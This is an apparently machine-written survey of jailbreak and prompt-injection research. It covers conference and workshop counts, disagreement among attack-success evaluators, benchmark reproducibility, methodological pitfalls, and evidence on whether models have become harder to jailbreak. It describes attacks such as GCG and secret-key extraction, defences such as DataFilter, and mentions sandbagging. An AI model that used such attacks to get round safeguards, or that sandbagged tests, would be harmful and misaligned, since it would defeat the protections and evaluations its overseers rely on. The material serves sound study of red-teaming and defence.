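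| Topic chosen by the problem the paper solves | Papers that use machine learning as a tool |

The general limits should have little effect on the share of papers about jailbreaks, unless jailbreak researchers submit unusually many papers. The rules on machine learning could lower that share even while jailbreak research grows, because organisers use them to reject some papers before review. The rules could also raise the quality of the remaining papers, and so their chances of acceptance. To separate these effects, USENIX would need to publish the number of submissions, desk rejections and acceptances for each topic.

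## Conferences and workshops devoted to trustworthy machine learning

The main programme of CCS 2025 had one title on prompt injection and none on jailbreaks. AISec, a one-day workshop at the same event, had five titles on these subjects among its 24 papers. Specialist meetings like this have multiplied since ChatGPT's release, and counts of papers at the large conferences exclude them. Those that publish formal proceedings are still too small to have drawn many papers away from the main conferences.

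### AISec

AISec covers both the use of machine learning for security, such as detecting malware, and the security of machine learning itself. The 2025 workshop was the 18th, so the first was in 2008 if it has met every year.

AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) lists 24 papers, of which 10 (42%) concern language models. Three of those 10 mention prompt injection in their titles, two mention jailbreaks, and five cover other topics, such as a method for identifying which model wrote a piece of code. The remaining 14 papers deal with subjects including speech recognition for ships' radio and fraud on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The best paper award went to a paper on detecting phishing emails.

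The 2026 workshop had 39 papers, according to AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026), an increase of 63%. Of these, 24 were about the security and privacy of AI and 15 about using AI for security. Both award-winning papers deal with attacks on language models. One uses prompt injection as a defence against hackers who rely on language models, and the other examines data leakage in guardrails and automated jailbreak tools. Both runners-up test AI agents.

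AISec's calls for papers changed later than its papers did. Only three of the 29 topics in the 2025 call clearly concerned generative AI or agents. The call still described deep learning as a recent development and invited work on botnets and "big data", so parts of the text were probably many years old. The 2026 call has 35 topics, ten of them under a new heading, "AI Safety and Trustworthiness". They include red teaming, guardrails for agents, tests for dangerous capabilities, and sandbagging (when a model deliberately does badly on a test).

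Neither call mentions jailbreaks or prompt injection by name, although a fifth of the 2025 papers had one of these terms in the title. Researchers presumably thought that "adversarial learning" covered both topics. The date a topic first appears in a call shows when the organisers added it, which can be well after researchers began working on it.

### SaTML

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is a full conference rather than a workshop. Its first programme chairs were Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot. Papernot (2022) announced it in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* and set out three aims: to understand the weaknesses of machine learning systems, to explore their robustness, and to help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community". At the time, researchers in this area published at machine learning, language-processing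 and security conferences, each with its own reviewers and standards.

Papernot posted the announcement in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026) describes the conference's purpose in nearly the same words as the announcement. The 2026 call lists eight topics, including attacks, defences, privacy and fairness, but doesn't mention language models. The topics are general enough to cover jailbreaks as easily as image classifiers, so the organisers had little reason to change them.

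#### Submissions and acceptances

SaTML's first edition took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. Later ones were in Toronto, Copenhagen and Munich. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from IEEE TCSP's *2023 TCSP Business Meeting* (2023) and IEEE TCSP's *2025 TCSP Business Meeting* (2025), slides by the IEEE group that sponsors both SaTML and the much older Symposium on Security and Privacy:

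| Year | SaTML submissions | SaTML accepted | Symposium submissions | Symposium accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 40 (26%) | 1,147 | 196 (17%) |
| 2024 | 158 | 34 (22%) | 1,463 | 261 (18%) |
| 2025 | – | about 58 (estimate) | 1,740 | 256 (15%) |
| 2026 | – | about 60 (estimate) | 1,995 | 253 (13%) |

SaTML doesn't seem to have published totals for 2025 and 2026, so the figures for those years are rough. The 2025 estimate is based on the length of the proceedings. In 2023, 40 papers filled 704 pages, an average of 17.6 pages each (dblp, *SaTML 2023*, 2023). The 2025 proceedings run to 1,026 pages in two volumes (IEEE, 2025), enough for about 58 papers of that average length.

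The estimate for 2026 assumes that all three days were as full as the first, which had 21 papers. In SaTML's *Program* (2026), posters for all accepted submissions are numbered from 1 to 123. If that means 123 papers were accepted, about half of them had no talk. The numbers may instead have been assigned at submission.

Submissions to SaTML hardly grew at first. They rose by 4% from 2023 to 2024, while those to the Symposium rose by 28% and the number of safety papers at the large machine learning conferences nearly quadrupled. SaTML's attendance rose from 140 to 200 according to IEEE TCSP's *2024 TCSP Business Meeting* (2024), but the slides from a year later give the second figure as 163, which may be a correction.

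#### Language models in the programme

None of the 40 titles from 2023 mentions a language model. Their topics are fair classifiers, leaks of training data, backdoors, adversarial examples and mathematical proofs of robustness. The papers almost certainly predate ChatGPT's release, which came only ten weeks before the conference.

Of the 21 titles on the first day of the 2026 conference, 5 (24%) mention language models, prompt injection or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before answering. A sixth, about how companies secure generative AI, could also count. The increase is clear, because if the five papers were distributed at random among the 61 titles from both years, all five would be from 2026 only about 0.3% of the time.

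The true share for 2026 could be quite different from 24%, though, because SaTML groups talks by subject, and three of the five papers were in the same session. Looking at only part of the programme would have been misleading in 2025. SaTML's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a series of social media posts, describes 23 papers from the last two days of that year's conference. None of the descriptions mentions a language model, and the closest is about the image-and-text model CLIP, but the proceedings include the well-known jailbreak paper by Chao and colleagues.

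None of the 21 titles from 2026 contains "jailbreak". Two of the papers are defences against prompt injection:

- DataFilter is a separate model that removes malicious instructions from outside material before the main model reads it. In the authors' tests, it cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero.
- BinaryShield turns a suspicious prompt into a coded fingerprint. A company can then warn its other services about an attack without showing them what a user typed, which privacy rules may forbid.

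A third paper, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, applies mathematical proofs of robustness, an older idea from image research, to RAG. Its method divides the passages that a model looks up into groups, gets a separate answer from each group, and combines the answers. If an attacker has planted a false passage in one group out of five, the other four can outweigh it. For some questions, the paper proves a minimum answer quality that holds even against an attacker who knows how the defence works, as long as the number of planted passages is limited.

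#### Competitions

SaTML also runs competitions. In one 2024 competition, some teams tried to stop a language model from revealing a secret in its instructions, and others tried to extract it. One 2025 competition tested Android malware detectors over time and under attack. Both 2026 competitions were capture-the-flag contests, in which teams try to break into a system to find hidden data. One involved databases designed to protect privacy, and the other involved AI agents.

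Competitions suit this subject because the attackers are outsiders trying to break the defence. Researchers who invent a defence usually also choose the attacks they test it against. They may overlook an attack that would work, and they have little incentive to find it.

### New workshops

Most workshops on the safety and security of language models are only a few years old:

| Workshop | Host conference | First year | Theme |
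|---|---|---|---|
| AISec | CCS | 2008 | AI and security |
| AdvML-Frontiers | ICML | 2022 | Adversarial machine learning |
| RTML | ICLR | 2023 | Trustworthy large-scale models |
| ARTMAN | CCS | 2023 | Resilient systems that use machine learning |
| SoLaR | NeurIPS | 2023 | Socially responsible language-model research |
| Secure and Trustworthy LLMs | ICLR | 2024 | Security and reliability of language models |
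| Next Generation of AI Safety | ICML | 2024 | Safety of newer AI systems |
| Red Teaming GenAI | NeurIPS | 2024 | Finding faults in generative AI |
| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS | 2024 | Safety of generative AI |
| LAMPS | CCS | 2024 | Privacy and security of large models |
| Building Trust in LLMs | ICLR | 2025 | Trust in language models |
| LLMSEC | ACL | 2025 | Security of language models |
| SAFE-ML | ICST (software testing) | 2025 | Secure and verifiable machine learning |
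| SPAIML | ECAI (general AI) | 2025 | Security and privacy in AI |
| RAISE | ESORICS (security) | 2026 | AI security in practice |

Thirteen of these 15 workshops started in 2023 or later, but that overstates the change, because workshops often last only a year or two and the table leaves out older ones that have ended. The themes are better evidence of the change, since several of the newer workshops are specifically about language models or generative AI, which would have been an unusual subject for a security workshop in 2022.

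AI has also become a common theme at the conferences that host these workshops. ACM CCS's *Co-located and Sponsor Events* (2025) lists 21 workshops and similar events, at least six of which are about AI. These include AISec, LAMPS, ARTMAN, and events on deepfakes, AI in mobile apps, and how people deal with the privacy and security of AI.

The spread to software testing and general AI conferences suggests that interest in the subject now extends well beyond security and machine learning. But the new workshops can be tiny, so the number of workshops is a poor measure of the number of papers. AI-SS, a workshop on AI safety and security that first met in 2026, received 18 submissions, 11 of them from researchers in the UK, and accepted 7 (Li, *Co-Chair (TPC Chair)'s Report*, 2026). RAISE's *1st Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems* (2026) offered a second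 submission deadline only if enough people registered an interest.

Readers also can't tell from a workshop's theme how many of its papers are about jailbreaks. Part of the poster list NeurIPS published for a 2024 workshop includes *Zer0-Jack*, a jailbreak for models that process images as well as text, and a paper on jailbreak defences that make models refuse harmless requests, but also papers on explaining generative models and on reconstructing training data. The titles ICLR (2025) lists for Building Trust in LLMs range from red teaming in Asia-Pacific languages to why groups of AI agents fail. A proper count would require going through each workshop's titles, as for CCS and NDSS.

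### Advantages of specialist venues

The clearest advantage of workshops is speed. The main deadline for ICLR 2023 was too early for research on ChatGPT, but a workshop at the same conference lists *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* as one of its two oral presentations (RTML, 2023).

The timetables for more recent meetings show similar differences:

| Venue | Submission to decision | Submission to event |
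|---|---|---|
| RAISE 2026 | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| AISec 2025 | 5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| SaTML 2026 | 11 weeks | 26 weeks |

SaTML takes about as long to review papers as a large machine learning conference, because its process includes an early round of rejections and a two-week phase in which authors can discuss their papers with reviewers and revise them.

Specialist venues can also gather reviewers who know the subject. AISec's 2026 programme committee had about 140 members, many of whom work at companies that build or sell AI systems, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon. The committee was nearly as large as that of NDSS 2025, which had 167 members and 1,311 papers to review.

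Language models have brought together researchers who used to work separately. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, argues that methods for studying conventional machine learning are insufficient for these models. Language models have no single purpose, are often proprietary, and interact with users through open-ended conversation, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. The organisers therefore invited researchers from AI, security, privacy and language processing. A two-day event at Stanford in 2026 also included companies. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, presented prompt injection attacks it had found on real websites, and a researcher from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, spoke about protecting AI agents that browse the web.

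Another benefit of specialist venues is that they publish papers that criticise earlier work or report that something fails. AISec invites papers that take "a critical look at prior research", and in 2026 it added a category for new benchmarks. Its 2025 papers include *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* and *Rethinking How to Evaluate Language Model Jailbreak*. SaTML has published such papers since its first year, when *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* examined the gap between academic research on adversarial machine learning and practice. General conferences publish such criticism too, and the essay by Rando and colleagues, which is just as critical of the field, appeared at ICML.

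### Objections

The most common objection is that workshops review papers less strictly. *Accepted papers*, from a workshop on evaluating AI models, reports that 188 of 244 submissions (77%) were accepted. A typical large conference accepts about a quarter. AI-SS accepted 44% of the papers it reviewed.

A high acceptance rate means that a workshop paper provides less evidence of quality, and that a count including workshops will contain more weak papers. It doesn't prove careless reviewing, since a committee with 16 papers to read can give each one more attention than a conference with thousands.

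This objection applies much less to SaTML, which differs from the main machine learning conferences more in size and subject than in how it reviews papers. Its acceptance rate was 26% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, close to theirs, and reviewers and authors don't know each other's names. For the first edition, SaTML's *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* set out a system in which a reviewer could oversee minor changes before a paper was published.

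Adding workshop papers to a count of conference papers can also count the same work twice. *Call for papers* (2025), for a workshop at the machine learning conference UAI, invites two-page abstracts of work that has already been published, and the workshop is non-archival. This is useful for people who want to discuss their research, but it makes the workshop's list of papers unsuitable for such a count.

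AISec and SaTML differ in that they publish formal proceedings. AISec's 2026 call for papers excludes work that substantially overlaps with published papers, and SaTML's 2025 call does the same but allows preprints. Their papers can therefore be added to a count of main-track papers with little risk of duplication, although most will also be on arXiv.

The organisers' careers suggest that these specialist venues are not far removed from other research, at least in security. Critics might also worry about isolation, because specialists who review only one another's papers could lose touch with the rest of security or machine learning and leave some habits unchallenged, such as testing attacks on the same few sets of forbidden questions. Papernot, who helped found SaTML, was a programme chair of the Symposium on Security and Privacy for 2026. Alina Oprea, the Symposium's general chair that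 year, co-wrote a paper at the first SaTML and gave a keynote on the risks of generative AI at AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024). Konrad Rieck, a programme chair of SaTML 2026, also reviewed for AISec.

These are senior researchers, and a student who has published only at workshops on language-model safety may have had much less contact with other fields. The workshops at machine learning conferences could also be more isolated from security research than AISec is.

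### Effect on the main conferences

Specialist venues can reduce the number of papers at the main conferences only if authors have to choose between them. Authors who publish a paper at AISec or SaTML can't publish it again at ICLR or CCS. They can if they first present it at a workshop without formal proceedings, and such workshops may even help the main conferences by giving authors early criticism.

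SaTML competes most directly with ICLR. Its deadline for 2026 was 24 September 2025, and ICLR papers are usually due at about the same time of year. But SaTML's 152 submissions for 2023 equalled only about 3% of the 4,833 papers that ICLR reviewed that year, and ICLR has since grown to several times that size. Even if every SaTML author had chosen ICLR instead, ICLR's totals would have changed little.

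SaTML had a smaller effect on security conferences than it could have. It received 158 submissions for 2024, equal to 11% of the number sent to the Symposium on Security and Privacy. Both venues grew, but the Symposium grew much faster, receiving 316 more submissions in 2024 than in 2023, twice SaTML's total.

AISec alone can't explain why the main CCS conference had so few papers with "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" in their titles. Even if all five of AISec's such papers from 2025 had appeared at CCS instead, CCS's share would have risen from 0.3% to only 1.9% (6 of 321), still below the 3.0% at NDSS 2026.

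The actual effect was probably smaller, because CCS would have rejected some of these papers and may already have done so. A main conference might have turned down a workshop paper, its authors might have thought it too preliminary to submit, or they might have been able to publish it at CCS but wanted to present it sooner. The main conference loses a paper only in the last case, and a list of titles doesn't show which case applies.

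Telling them apart would require knowing where authors had submitted each paper before, and where they would have sent it if the workshop hadn't existed. Conferences have some of this information in their submission systems but rarely share it. An anonymous survey of AISec and SaTML authors would be easier to arrange and could answer both questions. Without one, the size of these venues is the best evidence that they mostly grew alongside the main conferences.

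## Reviews of what the papers contain

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, read 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that an evaluator judges to have made the model misbehave, but only 5 developed their own definition of harm. Other reviews found benchmark code that doesn't run and papers that omit the exact model tested. Some companies' models have nevertheless become much harder to jailbreak, though it is unclear how much published research contributed.

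### How papers define a successful attack

In June 2025, Wan and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the ACM Digital Library, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI for papers that mention red teaming together with "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline", and found 433. Two of the researchers screened every abstract and kept 99 papers, then read these in full and kept 76. Each coded half of the papers for the definition of harm, the evaluator and the results reported, and they then checked all the codes together.

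Twenty-three papers gave no definition of harm, another 23 took one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the model that judged the responses. (Some papers combined approaches.)

Borrowing a definition of a successful attack makes papers easier to compare only if they borrow the same one, and these papers measured success in different ways. To judge responses, 39 papers used specialised classifiers, 35 used a general language model, 14 searched for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and 13 relied on people. These methods can give different results for the same response. In one of the team's examples, a model agrees to explain how to make a bomb and then gives a recipe for a sauce. A search for refusal phrases alone would probably count this as a successful attack, but the team's human label is a failure.

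Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They ran GCG, a well-known 2023 attack, on two fairly small Meta models with the same 520 harmful requests, then judged the 1,040 responses with eight evaluators. The lead author also labelled every response by hand, using criteria written in advance, and counted 48 successes.

| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
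|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
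| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

For Llama-3, the success rate ranges from 1.9% to 7.7% on identical text. The evaluators at these two extremes also disagree about which model is weaker. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-2 look more vulnerable and OpenAI Moderation makes Llama-3 look more vulnerable, while the human labels show little difference. (Only the OpenAI result is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.)

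The two classifiers make different mistakes. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labels didn't count as successes, and 32 of these appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

An evaluator can also get the right total when its errors cancel out. The GPT-4o judge that used a scale without criteria missed 16 real successes and added 16 false ones, so it counted 48, the same number as the human. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns against treating such a match as proof that an evaluator works. It also recommends checking an evaluator again whenever its language model is replaced, because the earlier validation may no longer hold.

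The success rate also depends on the cutoff. The same judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and Wan and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as a success. Counting only a 5, as some papers do, would have cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

The experiment is limited because one person labelled the responses, the requests were all in English, and both models were old by 2026. The review also covers only papers that describe their work as red teaming, so it misses many jailbreak papers.

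Evaluators do agree about large differences between attacks. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that changes the model itself, and all eight evaluators rated it far more successful than GCG, though their success rates for Llama-3 ranged from 65.8% to 97.1%.

### Comparing results from many papers

Disagreements this large matter because jailbreak papers often report small improvements. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Rando complains that many papers just modify a known attack and raise its success rate by about 5%. Changing the evaluator moved the success rate on Llama-3 by 5.8 percentage points for GCG and 31 points for the other attack. If a paper copies an older attack's success rate from an earlier publication instead of rerunning the attack, readers can't tell whether the new attack is better or the new evaluator is more lenient.

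Someone could rerun every attack from ten papers with the same evaluator, but this is much harder with hundreds of papers, especially when some don't fully describe their evaluators. The literature can therefore grow quickly without making it much clearer which attacks and defences work best.

The number of attempts also affects the success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. In their medical analogy, nobody would compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. If an attack on a given model has a 10% chance of working on each attempt, its measured success rate will be about 10% with one attempt per request, but about 65% (1 − 0.9^10) with ten independent attempts if a request counts as a success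 when any of them works.

Despite these problems, the success rates that researchers report appear to be accurate on average. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran each one under settings as close as possible to the original. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results differed more, by an average of 5.7 points, and ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher.

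This is fairly good evidence against widespread exaggeration, though the procedure favoured high success rates. The agents got an extra chance to correct their code when a result was more than 10 points too low, but not when it was too high. And an average difference of 5.7 points is still about as large as the improvements that Rando complains about.

### Does the benchmark code run?

Results on a shared benchmark are comparable only if everyone runs the same code. Chu and colleagues tested the code for the 31 benchmarks in their collection, which cover jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently tried to run each available repository on the same server. They gave up on a repository after four hours of setup and debugging, and where their results differed, the team used the better result. Testing took more than 220 hours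 of work.

| Result | Benchmarks (of 31) |
|---|---|
| Public repository | 27 (87%) |
| Code runs, with or without changes | 21 (68%) |
| Code runs without changes | 12 (39%) |
| Installation guide without flaws | 5 (16%) |
| Ethical considerations in the repository | 2 (6%) |

Of the 31 benchmark papers, 39% had a repository that ran without changes and 6% had one that included ethical considerations. Chu and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as shares of repositories, but the shares of the 27 public repositories are 44% and 7%. Of the 12 jailbreak benchmarks, 4 ran without changes.

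The most common problems were incompatible versions of software packages and file paths that existed only on the original authors' computers. These are often easy to fix, but two people may fix them differently. When a change to OpenAI's software library stopped some of the benchmarks from working, one tester rewrote the affected code and the other added a workaround. Both versions ran, but each differed slightly from the original benchmark. The results that two papers report on the same benchmark may therefore come from different code.

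Most of the papers discuss ethics, so the lack of ethical considerations is mainly a problem with the repositories. JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, has a public companion repository with 940 responses marked as successful jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues found no warning or restriction on access.

The team then compared how many citations per day each benchmark had received since publication. Benchmarks with a prominent author had far more citations, with a correlation of 0.71 between citations per day and the most prominent author's h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers). Benchmarks with runnable code also had more citations than those without accessible code. But citations had no significant link to coding standards, such as how easy the code is to maintain.

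Prominent researchers may design better benchmarks, so the correlation doesn't prove that their reputation attracts citations. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use, because researchers can cite a benchmark without running it. Still, researchers seem to have little incentive to write code that is easy to maintain.

Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in code quality from 2023 to 2024, apart from more installation guides. This is weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because they compared only two benchmarks from the first half of 2023 with three from the second half of 2024. Ordinary research papers on these subjects were less likely than the benchmarks to have a public repository, and only 44% had one.

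### Common pitfalls in security research

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed research on language models and security more broadly. They searched four leading security conferences and four leading software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024. From more than 1,000 candidates, they chose 72 papers that study the security of language models or use the models for a security task.

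Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls. Two people assessed each paper separately and then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled the 25 hardest of the 648 decisions. The reviewers could mark a pitfall as present, partly present or likely present:

| Pitfall | Present | Including partly or likely present |
|---|---|---|
| Not identifying the exact model | 53 | 62 (86%) |
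| Testing a model on data it may have seen in training | 15 | 47 (65%) |
| Applying conclusions to models not tested | 14 | 34 (47%) |
| Cutting off inputs too long for the model | 14 | 24 (33%) |
| Using one fixed prompt or an inadequate one | 13 | 23 (32%) |
| Overlooking a model's reliance on irrelevant patterns | 4 | 22 (31%) |
| Training on internet data without checking for tampering | 3 | 20 (28%) |
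| Using a model's labels without checking them | 8 | 15 (21%) |
| Training on text written by other models | 10 | 10 (14%) |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the average was 3.6, counting those partly or likely present. The papers acknowledged only about 16% of these pitfalls. Sixty-two papers did not precisely identify a model, and none of them mentioned this as a limitation.

Evertz and colleagues also compared six topics, counting only pitfalls marked as present:

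| Topic | Papers | Average pitfalls per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software vulnerabilities | 6 | 2.5 |
| Detecting software vulnerabilities | 15 | 2.1 |
| Security of language models | 24 | 1.8 |
| Safety of generative AI | 14 | 1.8 |
| Generating secure code | 5 | 1.6 |
| Fuzzing (testing software with unusual inputs) | 8 | 1.4 |

Jailbreak research belongs to the third and fourth topics, which are close to the overall average of 1.9, so it doesn't seem unusually careless for security research on language models. The differences at the top and bottom of the table may not mean much because they depend on so few papers.

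To show why exact model names matter, Evertz and colleagues tested several versions of the same models. They gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and another, dated less than three months later, did so in 16.1%. An attempt counted as successful if the key appeared in the response, so disagreements about harm can't explain the difference. Reporting the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" therefore leaves out information that can change the result more than threefold.

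But a pitfall doesn't necessarily make a paper's conclusions wrong. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues found no signs that seven models had seen a popular set of software vulnerabilities during training. The reviewers' initial judgements also agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review is more convincing as evidence that poor reporting is common than as an estimate of how many findings are false.

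### The argument that the field is making little progress

Better reporting would solve many of these problems. Rando and colleagues argue that there is a deeper one. In their view, the field has moved from narrow problems with images to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress. Their essay contains no new measurements. It draws on earlier studies and compares six areas of research, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. For jailbreaks, the argument has five steps:

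1. Success is hard to define. A wrong label on an image is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers first looked for refusal phrases and later asked other language models to judge. Those judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it can also get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful responses that the judge misses.
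2. Attackers have no natural limits. The fixed limits from image research have no counterpart for jailbreaks, and some studies even let attackers retrain the model. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. If a user types a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the user learns nothing new.
3. The strongest attacks are hard to find automatically. Standard optimisation methods work well on images but badly on text, and human experts often do better than automated attacks. A defence that stops every automated attack may therefore fail against a determined person.
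4. Defences have no firm theoretical basis. Without a formal goal or a limit on attackers, researchers can't prove that a defence works. They also have to check that the model remains useful, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless.
5. Results are hard to reproduce. Companies change their models without announcing it, and a commercial chatbot may include several hidden filters. Other researchers often can't test the same system again.

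Measurements now directly support the first and last steps. Wan and colleagues showed how much success rates depend on the evaluator, and Evertz and colleagues showed how much they can vary between versions of a model. The second step is a conceptual argument, which an experiment can't settle. The third is a claim about the methods available when the essay first appeared in February 2025, so better automated attacks could make it out of date. The prediction about the next decade is a judgement based on how slowly research on images has progressed.

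Rando and colleagues want researchers to state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real security problem or to improve scientific understanding. They accept that showing a serious weakness can be valuable even without a precise definition of harm. For work meant to improve understanding, they recommend narrow problems with clear rules, as in image research.

Rando's own essay is more specific, advising researchers to avoid new jailbreaks unless they expect to find a new kind of vulnerability or break a defence that others believe to be strong. Rando compares the competition for higher success rates to the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Rando's claim that most jailbreak papers look alike is based on impression rather than a count.

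Two position papers share some of these concerns. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that language-model research may repeat a pattern from the past decade, in which many defences seemed effective until later tests exposed their flaws. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), which includes case studies, argues that current evaluations introduce noise and bias at several stages.

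### Alternative views

One of the four objections Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field looks less successful because it has moved from simplified problems to real security problems. They don't directly rebut this, but they later argue that if researchers can't solve narrow, well-defined problems, they have little hope of solving broader ones.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors by image classifiers, because a model should not give certain information in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that this rule is hard to define and test. The same information can take many forms, and someone may be able to assemble it from answers to several harmless questions.

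According to the essay, systems with several layers of protection do protect users, but their complexity and secrecy make independent testing harder, so serious weaknesses may go unnoticed. This is a response to people who think that several layers could make failures rare enough.

The last objection is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that models have improved little against the strongest ones. This distinction matters more as models become more capable, because a single successful attack could do greater harm.

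Rando's essay also reports colleagues' argument that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that could eventually lead to breakthroughs. Rando largely agrees, but thinks those people would usually learn more from other problems. The reviews of existing papers don't settle this disagreement, because the benefits might appear only years later and in different research.

### Evidence of progress in 2025 and 2026

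The best evidence of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests of models released up to October 2025. For certain kinds of harmful request, the institute's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this was the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. All three sources appear to describe the same result, so they don't independently confirm it.

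Measuring how long experts take to jailbreak a model avoids some of the problems with success rates. It shows how well the model withstands skilled people who adapt to its defences, which is closer to the worst case that concerns Rando and colleagues. But the time also depends on the testers' skill, and the 40-fold figure compares only two models.

The improvement was also uneven. According to Davies, jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. The results support both sides of the argument, because jailbreaking some models has become much harder but determined experts can still do it.

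In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This weakens the claim that strong attacks have to come from people. It also suggests that defences that take experts several hours to break may not stay that difficult.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compares three Anthropic models under the same conditions. It drew on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five language-model judges agreed. All the models resisted most attacks. For the two types of attack that the study used on all three models, the success rates were:

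| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the easiest to jailbreak, so robustness can fall from one version to the next, even at a company whose models resist most attacks. This comparison is much fairer than one between separate papers because it used the same judges for every model, though the judges may share some errors.

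It is harder to say whether the growing number of papers helped produce the improvements. Davies attributes them to investment in engineering and finds that more capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. Scores on capability tests explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Rando mostly credits closed systems with many components. Published research could still have contributed under either explanation, since engineers may have taken ideas from papers or tested their defences against published attacks.

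No study seems to trace companies' defences back to particular papers. Without one, the fact that research grew while some models' defences improved is only weak evidence that one caused the other. Even if published research was essential, a few of the hundreds of papers could account for most of its effect.
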